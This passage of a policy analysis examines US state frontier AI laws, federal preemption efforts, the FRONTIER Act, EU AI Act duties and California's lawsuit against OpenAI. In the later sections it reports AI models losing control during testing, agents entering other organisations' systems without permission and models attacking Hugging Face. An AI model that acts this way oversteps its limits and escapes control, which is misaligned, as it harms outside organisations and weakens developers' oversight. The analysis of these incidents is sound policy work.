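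Supporters never introduced an agreed text, so nobody can say which duties preemption would have removed. Attaching preemption to a popular bill wasn't enough to get it passed, and Trump signed his executive order days after the attempt failed.

### The executive order, instrument by instrument

The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave several agencies deadlines. The table's last column covers only SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

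| Instrument | Deadline | Known result by December 2026 | Known effect on the two laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 10 January 2026 | Launched 9 January; the department joined a suit against Colorado in April | No suit |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | 11 March 2026 | No list naming either law | Neither named |
| Broadband funding condition | 11 March 2026 | No finding against California or New York | Neither suspended |
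| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) disclosure standard | Start within 90 days of the Commerce list | No standard adopted | None |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July | None; the theory concerns other laws |

The AI Litigation Task Force exists only to challenge state AI laws. Attorney General Pam Bondi launched it with an internal memo, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. Its lawyers may argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. The preemption argument is weak against SB 53 because no federal regulation sets rules for frontier safety plans, which leaves little for the state law to conflict with.

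The order required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't tell a model what to say, so they could belong only in the second group. Being listed would make a state ineligible for some broadband money and suggest its law as a target for the task force, but it wouldn't invalidate the law.

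A state could lose whatever remains of its broadband grant after it has paid to build networks. The order also directed agencies to consider giving other grants only to states that agree not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money. Such agreements could be the quickest way for the executive branch to free a lab from its duties under state law, because a state that signed one would stop enforcing its AI laws without any court ruling.

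The condition on broadband funding would also be easy to challenge. Congress controls federal spending, and an agency can add conditions only where Congress has authorized it to. A state could argue that Congress funded broadband to connect homes to the internet and never made AI policy a condition. The Senate had also just refused to add a similar condition to the broadband statute. The administration would have to show that the statute already authorizes the condition, which is presumably why the order limits it to "the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

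The assignment closest to what the frontier laws do went to the FCC, which was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A valid federal regulation can override state law, but the FCC's authority covers communications by wire and radio, which doesn't include training a model. In 2019 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's attempt to block state net neutrality laws because the commission had disclaimed the authority over broadband that it needed. A standard for AI models would face a similar objection that the FCC lacks the necessary authority.

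If the FCC won anyway, labs would have to report to it under its standard. They would save time only if that standard required less than the states do or gave them longer to comply.

The FTC's assignment rests on a more unusual theory. Federal law bans deceptive business practices. Under this theory, a state that requires a developer to change a model's truthful answer is requiring deception, so federal law overrides the requirement. Suppose a hiring program correctly predicts that applicants from one town will leave a job sooner, and a state law makes the developer adjust their scores. An employer who took the adjusted scores for the program's actual predictions would be misled, but the developer could prevent that by disclosing the adjustment.

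On 1 July 2026, sixteen weeks after the deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast reported that, under the proposal, federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement mainly announces how an agency reads a statute, and courts can read the statute differently.

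Even if the courts accepted the theory, it wouldn't apply to the frontier laws, because a developer can comply with SB 53 without changing its model's output.

### The Colorado case

The administration's one prominent lawsuit concerned Colorado's SB24-205, a 2024 act very different from state frontier AI laws. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. High-risk systems included those that help decide who gets a job or a place at a school. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

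xAI, which makes Grok, sued on 9 April. It argued that the act would force it to redesign or retrain Grok to express Colorado's views on fairness, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argued that Colorado was regulating conduct outside its borders, because the act applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident.

The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later with a different claim, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The act exempted AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department argued that Colorado was therefore authorising discrimination by race and sex, in breach of the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. No equivalent claim applies to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which classify companies by computing power and revenue.

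No court ruled on any of this before Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, with lighter disclosure rules that begin in 2027. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) attributed the repeal to industry pressure and legal challenges, so the lawsuits may have contributed to it even without a judgment. But Polis had expressed doubts about the act when he signed it in 2024, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), and he had since asked Congress to override it. Newsom, by contrast, has been asking for a stronger SB 53.

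When the FTC published its proposal in July, its main example was a law that Colorado had already replaced.

### Could the courts strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act?

A challenger would probably rely on the commerce clause and the First Amendment.

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even where Congress hasn't legislated. Courts usually strike down state laws that favour local companies over outsiders. SB 53 doesn't do that, and several of the companies it burdens most have their headquarters in California.

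A challenger could argue instead that California is controlling conduct elsewhere, since a developer that trains in Texas must publish a framework covering that work. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in the 2023 pork case. Farmers in other states had to change how they raised pigs to sell pork in California, and the Court held that such effects alone don't invalidate a law.

Under the remaining commerce clause test, a court would strike down SB 53 only if its burden on interstate commerce were clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. If five large developers each spent $16.5 million a year on compliance, the high estimate from earlier, the total would be $82.5 million a year. The law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage, so preventing one incident of that size about every 12 years would offset the cost. At the low estimate of $0.9 million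 each, the law would have to prevent one about every 220 years. Nobody knows whether it will prevent any, and much of the benefit might go to people outside California. Still, a judge would struggle to find costs of this size clearly excessive.

New York's registration rule is a little more vulnerable because it bars unregistered developers from operating in the state. But states require many kinds of businesses to register, and this form is short.

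The First Amendment argument looks stronger. Forcing a company to speak can violate its rights, just as silencing it can. States may usually require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products, such as a food's ingredients. A frontier framework also requires the developer to explain when it thinks a model could become catastrophically dangerous and what it would do then. A company that considers such risks fanciful could argue that the state is making it take part in a debate.

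A free-speech challenge to a state AI law would have a useful precedent. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld an order blocking part of a state law that required online companies to assess, in written reports, whether their products exposed children to harmful material. The court thought the requirement probably compelled companies to give opinions on a contested subject.

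California could answer that the children's law pushed companies to restrict lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. SB 53 also lets a company set its own thresholds and describe its own practices. The quarterly summaries and incident reports go to the state confidentially, and governments routinely collect confidential reports from companies. A court that accepted part of the challenge might therefore strike down some publishing duties and leave the reports to the state in place.

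xAI has already brought a similar case against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data. It sued at the end of 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation, according to National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026). The trade secrets claim would be harder to make against SB 53, because developers may redact them. The speech claim carries over more easily.

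Challenging state laws under the First Amendment could also undermine a national transparency rule, though, because the amendment binds Congress and federal agencies too. If California can't make a developer publish its views on catastrophic risk, the FCC probably can't either. The commerce clause argument doesn't raise this problem because it applies only to states.

### The White House framework of March 2026

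The executive order also required the president's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. The resulting framework, released on 20 March 2026, would bar states from regulating AI development.

That would clearly cover the duty to keep a safety framework from the start of training and the reports on internal use. California could argue that requiring a report at release regulates the sale of a finished product, not its development. It would have a harder time defending most of its November proposals, because requiring tests during training and limiting AI systems that design their successors would regulate development.

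If Congress did not replace the state duties with federal ones, the framework would have much the same effect on a lab as the moratorium.

For now the framework is only a request. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supports preemption, said in May that Congress is "where preemption authority ultimately lies", as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

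### What has changed for the labs

SB 53 has been in force throughout 2026, and labs still have to prepare for New York's law to start on 1 January 2027. Developers of high-risk systems did avoid Colorado's original duties, but those duties concerned discrimination and wouldn't have restricted when a lab could train a frontier model.

The order hasn't discouraged the states with frontier laws much, either. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. Illinois added an audit requirement the following July, and New York's attorney general announced her enforcement unit in November. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states from introducing bills, but that would be hard to detect.

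The contest creates some uncertainty. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a court will block the RAISE Act before the company has to comply. If New York accounts for half of the earlier estimate for New York and Illinois together, preparing for the act costs between $0.4 million and $3.5 million. The expected waste is a fifth of that, or $80,000 to $700,000. A large developer would probably prepare anyway, because there would still be an 80 percent chance that it has to comply.

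Even if a court blocked a state law early in a case, an appeals court could restore it months later, so a careful company would keep its framework current and its compliance staff in place while the case continued. Doing so would cost money but needn't delay a model.

Uncertainty could cause more delay if states enacted Newsom's stricter proposals and the Justice Department then sued. A company would have to decide whether to build access for outside testers into its training systems before it knew whether the courts would uphold the requirement.

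## What the federal frontier bills of 2026 would change

The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill on frontier models, would replace most of the duties in the three state laws with federal ones, several of which are heavier. As introduced in July 2026, it would cut the number of agencies a large developer reports to from three to one. The version Representative Lori Trahan proposed in November might raise that number to four. Congress had passed neither version by early December.

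### The June draft

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released their first attempt, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June. The draft would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced their general privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws.

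In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had federal duties much like those in state laws. They would have had to publish and follow a safety framework. They would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Private organisations certified by CAISI would have audited them every six months. Penalties would have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

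Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the state frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave them in place. The draft's wording better supports Trahan's reading for duties that begin with training, such as keeping a framework. That reading is less certain for release reports, because the draft left states free to regulate what happens once a developer deploys a model.

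### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The sponsors then broke up the draft and put its rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. The text, in Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue:

| Federal tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
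|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A young lab that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years would count as large under the bill, although its revenue is far below the states' threshold. A company that earned $600 million a year but spent $800 million on AI over three years would count as large under the state laws but avoid the heavier federal duties.

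Most of those duties would be familiar to a developer that already complies with state law. All frontier developers would publish release reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also publish a framework, register each year, send quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and hire an independent auditor every year. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system.

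The bill goes further than the states in a few ways. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, while the states mostly let developers choose their own tests and limits. A theft of model weights or a loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and there is no exception for losses of control during testing. Under the bill, OpenAI might have had to report each of the more than 80 losses of control it disclosed to California.

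The bill is less strict in one respect, because it would let a developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons send its release report to the under secretary and publish it later.

### Independent verification and emergency orders

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the under secretary. The annual auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, while the IVO would judge, at least every six months, whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

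Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage has an expected loss of $10 million, so on a simple reading it passes if its benefits are worth more than that. In practice nobody knows the probability to within a factor of ten, and two competent IVOs could easily disagree.

After each assessment, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommended fixes and 30 days to report to the under secretary. It could keep training and releasing models in the meantime. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire an IVO or hiding information from it, but none simply for having inadequate safeguards. However, later regulations could require some fixes.

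An IVO would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, but it could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had warned the developer. The threat of losing its licence gives it a reason to flag too many problems, although wanting to keep a paying client also gives it a reason to overlook some. Fathom, which promotes this model of regulation, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a testing rule.

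The emergency order is the provision most likely to delay a model. If the Secretary of Commerce decided that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the department could suspend its training, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The secretary could then replace it with a renewable final order of up to 90 days, so a suspension could last 135 days before any renewal. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

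No state frontier law has an equivalent procedure. But the bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would get a hearing and a time limit, which an improvised restriction might not include.

### Which state duties would go

Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and assessments, or incident reporting. The bar has no end date, unlike the three-year bar in the June draft.

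The savings clauses preserve laws that apply to everyone, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for children, and states' control over how they buy and use AI themselves.

It's unclear what "new" means here. California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new, because they existed before the bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, but the summary isn't part of the bill. The table follows the sponsors' reading, and its last column assumes that the same state duty survives under a floor.

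| Duty | State duty under section 9(b) | Federal duty, compared with the strictest state | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and fee | Probably removed | **Heavier**: $10,000 a day for failing to register, against $1,000 in New York | Duplicated |
| Safety framework | Removed | **Heavier**: federal minimum requirements | Duplicated, but one document could serve |
| Internal-use summaries | Removed | Much the same | Duplicated |
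| Release report | Removed | Much the same | Duplicated, but one document could serve |
| Incident report | Removed | **Heavier**: covers more incidents | Duplicated |
| Whistleblower protection | **Kept** in California and Illinois | None | Kept |
| Ban on false statements about risk | Probably removed | Lighter: only knowing falsehoods in release reports | Kept |
| Annual audit | Removed in Illinois | Much the same | Duplicated, unless one audit serves both |
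| Six-monthly IVO assessment | None exists | **New**, for very large developers | Federal only |
| Emergency suspension | None exists | **New** | Federal only |
| Penalties | Removed with the duties | **Heavier**: up to $1 million per violation per day | Both apply |

The whistleblower rules should survive because none of the three areas covers an employer's treatment of its staff. The penalties would change most for small developers, because the state acts set no civil penalty for frontier developers below their revenue threshold, while the federal penalty for breaking the reporting rules would apply to all frontier developers.

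Daily penalties would also make it much more expensive to leave a document unpublished. A developer that released a model without its report and published the report 30 days later would risk $30 million under the bill, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

As introduced, the bill would also leave a gap between state and federal requirements. It sets no separate start date for preemption, so section 9(b) would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would not need a federal framework, audit or registration until a year later. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, California would lose its framework requirement that day, and no federal one would replace it until 1 July 2028. Release reports would continue without a break, but the under secretary would have up to 180 days to set up a way to report incidents.

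### What section 9(b) might leave to the states

The duties that section 9(b) would remove have caused no known delay. The section might still leave states free to adopt other duties that could cause delay. Of California's November proposals, it would clearly block mandatory testing by outsiders. But California could argue that it doesn't cover a shutdown order or a limit on AI systems that design their successors, because neither is a disclosure, an audit or an incident report.

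A developer could argue that a state shutdown power would interfere with the federal emergency procedure, and a court might agree. The June draft would have given developers a stronger defence, at least for three years, because it covered laws on model development in general.

### One developer under each arrangement

Suppose a very large developer operates in all three states after every state and federal duty has taken effect. In one year, it releases four new models and has one incident that every law covers. It also loses control of models during testing ten other times, but no one is hurt. Both its state registrations are due that year.

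A developer can publish one framework and one report per model for everyone. For each IVO assessment, the developer writes three documents: a response to the IVO, a report to the under secretary and a public version. The count excludes ordinary correspondence and extra copies of the same document.

Trahan hasn't released the text of her November bill, so the last two columns add today's state duties to those of H.R. 9925 as introduced. The third column shows the duties if states used their existing powers to accept compliance with federal rules as compliance with their own. Illinois would accept it for its whole act, while California and New York would accept it only for incident reports. The fourth column shows the duties if no state accepted it.

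| Per year | State laws alone | H.R. 9925 as introduced | Floor, with state acceptance | Floor, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Frameworks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Release reports | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Internal-use summaries | 12 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Incident reports | 3 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Audit and IVO documents | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| **Total documents** | **23** | **28** | **37** | **46** |
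| Audits and IVO assessments | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Agencies receiving filings | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

H.R. 9925 would set a ceiling on state regulation in the areas it covers, but it would still increase this developer's paperwork. The company would deal with one agency instead of three, but would write five more documents and go through three outside reviews instead of one. The federal total would be 18 documents, fewer than under state law, if the company had no harmless losses of control instead of ten, and 98 if it had 80.

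Even with a single agency, any state attorney general could opt in to receive the reports and sue for the federal penalties, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority. The number of officials who could sue might rise from three to 51.

The earlier cost estimates support the same conclusion. If each IVO assessment costs as much as the Illinois audit and the federal fee equals one state's, this developer would spend about $2.7 million to $33.5 million a year under the bill, compared with $2.2 million to $28.5 million under state law. A developer in the middle federal tier, which needs no IVO, would spend about $1.7 million to $23.5 million. The bill would therefore save mid-sized developers money and probably cost the largest ones more.

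None of this would change the release date in the earlier 60-day example, because staff could still write the release report during launch preparations.

### Why a floor might remove little duplication

Trahan's floor would spare only state laws more protective than the bill, and Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide which ones qualify.

If judges compared the laws duty by duty, most of today's state reporting duties might be preempted, because H.R. 9925 matches or exceeds them. The developer's document count would then be close to the 28 in the second column. If judges compared whole statutes, California could argue that all of SB 53 should survive because it includes whistleblower rules, which the July bill lacks.

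Even under the duty-by-duty reading, developers might not benefit for long. If California adopted its proposed 48-hour deadline for an equally broad set of incidents, its rule would be stricter than the federal one, and developers would have to report to both governments again. Any state could do the same with registration or quarterly summaries.

Congress could limit the duplication by requiring states to accept a federal filing wherever they ask for the same information, but nothing public shows whether Trahan's new text will include such a rule.

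Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Labour and consumer groups attacked the June draft mainly for restricting the states. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said the federation opposed any preemption of state authority over AI development. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called restricting state lawmakers "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. He argued that states had protected families from technology companies while Congress stalled.

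Trahan replied in an interview with Hendrix (2026), published as *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. She said she would accept preemption only alongside "the strongest possible federal standard", and that preemption without a real standard was just a moratorium. States would keep control over decisions that affect people directly, such as hiring, housing and credit. If Congress passed the draft in 2026, its bar on state laws would expire in December 2029, which she said would force Congress to check whether the law was working.

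H.R. 9925 dropped the end date, which weakened that last reply, but it also narrowed the range of state laws that would be preempted, which won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had considered the June draft the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because of its preemption clause. He called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gave a less favorable assessment.

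On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reported. Savings clauses are meant to prevent such lawsuits, but a company can still sue over where developing a model ends and using it begins. H.R. 9925 reduces the problem by listing three subjects, though lawyers could still dispute the meaning of "new".

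The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, on the forum LessWrong, also criticises H.R. 9925 for giving its new under secretary neither the $100 million a year nor the special hiring powers that the June draft authorised for CAISI. Even if this slowed the office, it wouldn't necessarily delay models. Developers wouldn't need an IVO until a year after the under secretary had licensed one with room for clients, so slow licensing would postpone the requirement. In the meantime, section 9(b) would prevent states from requiring similar assessments.

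Industry was divided. Two software and technology trade groups, BSA and ITIC, supported the June draft. Broadband Breakfast noted that CCIA, which wants one national approach, was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising H.R. 9925. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office responded to industry in a statement saying the July bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" and reserve the most oversight for the largest.

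### Rival bills

Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would also preempt state laws, but it covers far more than catastrophic risk. Her office's table of contents for the bill lists a duty of care for chatbot developers, reports on AI's effects on jobs, and online protections for children. National Law Review concluded that companies shouldn't expect lower compliance costs, because the bill's own requirements, including bias audits, are substantial. A frontier developer might no longer have to follow some state rules but take on duties that SB 53 doesn't impose.

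Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would require developers of the most expensive systems to remain able to shut them down. After a covered incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and developers that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Such an order could slow a developer more than any reporting rule, but only after a covered incident. The bill also overlaps with H.R. 9925, whose emergency procedure is meant to be exclusive, so Congress would have to reconcile the two if it passed both.

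### Congress after the November elections

The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. No hearing or vote is known to have followed. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 dies, and its supporters must reintroduce it. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

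Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. That makes a federal ceiling much less likely. Trahan may pursue her floor without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, has said he would reject a ceiling and is drafting an audit and disclosure bill with its own floor.

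To pass a floor, Democrats would still need at least four Republican senators, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. President Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would require about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

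Trump wants to replace state laws with few federal duties, while leading House Democrats want strong federal duties and want stricter state laws to survive. A compromise is possible, since Saxena quoted Democrat Sam Liccardo as saying that large developers and safety advocates both already support disclosure and outside audits. But developers should expect to comply with the state laws until the two sides agree on what states must give up.

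## What would still bind the labs without the state laws

Overriding SB 53 would save a developer only the work that nothing else requires. If a company spends 1,000 hours a year on its safety framework and would need 800 of them for a European version anyway, it would save 200 hours. European law covers most of what SB 53 requires large developers to write, though much of it goes to regulators instead of the public. General laws against deception and dangerous conduct would also still apply, and a lawsuit under them could delay training far longer than SB 53's paperwork does.

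### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trains the model. The heaviest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. A model that SB 53 covers will therefore also be presumed to have systemic risk if the developer sells it in the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

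A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that overlaps with SB 53. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework and gives the Commission's AI Office a full copy. By the time it releases a model in Europe, it also submits a report on the model's risk assessment, test results and safeguards. It can deliver the final report up to 15 business days late if it has already sent an interim one. Signatories usually also have to use independent evaluators, whereas SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

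The code's signatories also promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance. This resembles developers' duty under SB 53 to follow their own frameworks, and it could delay a model for the same reason.

The code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious damage to health or property. These rules cover some events that SB 53 misses. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that GPT-5.6 was among the models that attacked Hugging Face in July. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* implies that only one of the two models involved was unreleased. A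 cyberattack by a model already on sale in Europe looks reportable within five days, though OpenAI could answer that the unreleased model did the damage.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is more. For a company with $47 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $1.4 billion, or about 1,400 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. The powers are new, and the Commission may use them cautiously. The EU can also loosen its rules. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which are a separate part of the Act.

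### What European law would leave out

The code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and a release report in every case. Without SB 53, EU officials would still see a developer's bioweapons tests, but outside scientists who wanted to check the quality of those tests might not.

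European law also places few requirements on models that never reach the market. A lab that kept its strongest model in-house for a year, to write code or run experiments, might not have to send the EU a model report on it during that time, whereas SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risks.

European law also doesn't control when a developer can release a model in the United States. Suppose safety tests end on day 45, the SB 53 report takes another 5 days and the European report takes another 20. With both laws in force, the developer can release the model in California on day 50 and in Europe on day 65. Without SB 53, it could release the model in California on day 45, but still not until day 65 in Europe. If its launch preparations take until day 60, as in the earlier example, it would release the model in California on day 60 with or without SB 53.

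### California's suit against OpenAI

California can already pursue a frontier developer under laws other than SB 53. California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on 16 November 2026, and its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53, and IBTimes UK describes only the claims under the two older laws. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state base a claim on a breach of another statute.

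Under the first claim, the state says OpenAI misled people about how safely it tests its models and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state alleges that the company broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it kept experimental models in secure environments under constant watch. SB 53 forbids very similar conduct, because it requires large developers to follow their frameworks and not to mislead anyone about doing so. The state can evidently bring much of that case without the newer law.

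A public nuisance is something that harms or threatens a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a river. In its nuisance claim, California argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

California wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests and develops models. Engadget reported that the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, Barmann (2026) described the order as one to "cease such risky activities", which sounds broader. OpenAI could comply with the narrower version by building better safeguards, while the broader one could stop some experiments.

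Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. A court might instead count every misleading statement that reached a customer, which could make the total far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

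OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. He also said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

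No court has ruled on any of these allegations. But the subpoena dispute suggests that an investigation is a poor replacement for a regular reporting duty, because the state had to open a case, demand documents and then fight over what it received. Pusateri is right about singling out, at least so far, since a lawsuit binds only the company that loses it. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reported that Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic.

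### Why preemption would probably leave such suits alive

The main federal proposals target laws written for AI, while the Unfair Competition Law applies to businesses generally. H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, would preserve generally applicable laws. The Cruz and Blackburn version of the moratorium would also have preserved them unless they unduly burdened AI.

Even with a savings clause, federal law can still block a state lawsuit. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag even though Congress had expressly preserved such suits in its car safety statute. The federal government had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety equipment, and the Court held that the lawsuit would defeat that choice. OpenAI could similarly argue that a California judge who dictates its testing methods is interfering with federal standards. That argument would be fairly weak until a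 federal office had set detailed rules for testing.

The White House framework of March 2026 would give developers more room to challenge state lawsuits, because it would bar states from regulating AI development. Most consumer protection cases concern a finished product, but California's concerns what OpenAI does in its own research environment, so the company could argue that the state was regulating development through the courts. The claim about misleading statements would be less vulnerable to that argument than the nuisance claim, because a ban on deception doesn't regulate how a model is trained.

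The wording of a preemption clause would heavily affect which other state laws still bind the labs. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the federal law deregulating airlines blocked passengers' claims under an Illinois consumer fraud statute, because Congress had barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" prices, routes or services. The passengers could still sue for breach of contract, because the airline had made the contractual promises itself.

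### How a court order could delay training

A company can usually write required disclosures while its other work continues. A court, however, can order it to stop until a condition is met, which is the compulsory wait in the earlier formula for drag.

Suppose a judge orders a developer to stop one type of training until it has a secure environment for its agents. If engineers need 30 days to build the environment, an outside expert needs 10 days to check it, and the judge takes 20 days to approve it, that type of training stops for 60 days. If the company had already built the environment, it would still wait 30 days for the expert and the judge. If the judge let training continue during the work, the delay could be close to zero.

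Defying a court order is also riskier than paying a fine, because a judge can hold the company in contempt and keep adding sanctions until it obeys. SB 53's penalty section has no similar provision.

A final judgment could take years, and a settlement might require only what OpenAI has already done since July. But a judge can issue a temporary order early in a case. If the state seeks one under a statute that authorises injunctions and shows it will probably win, California courts presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, and the defendant must rebut that presumption.

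California is now using a consumer protection law to seek an order about how OpenAI builds models. That is a problem for Thierer and others who would rely on general laws partly to spare developers from such rules. A court order is also harder to plan for than SB 53, because a developer can read the statute but can't know in advance what testing a judge will consider adequate.

### Other suits and a binding agreement

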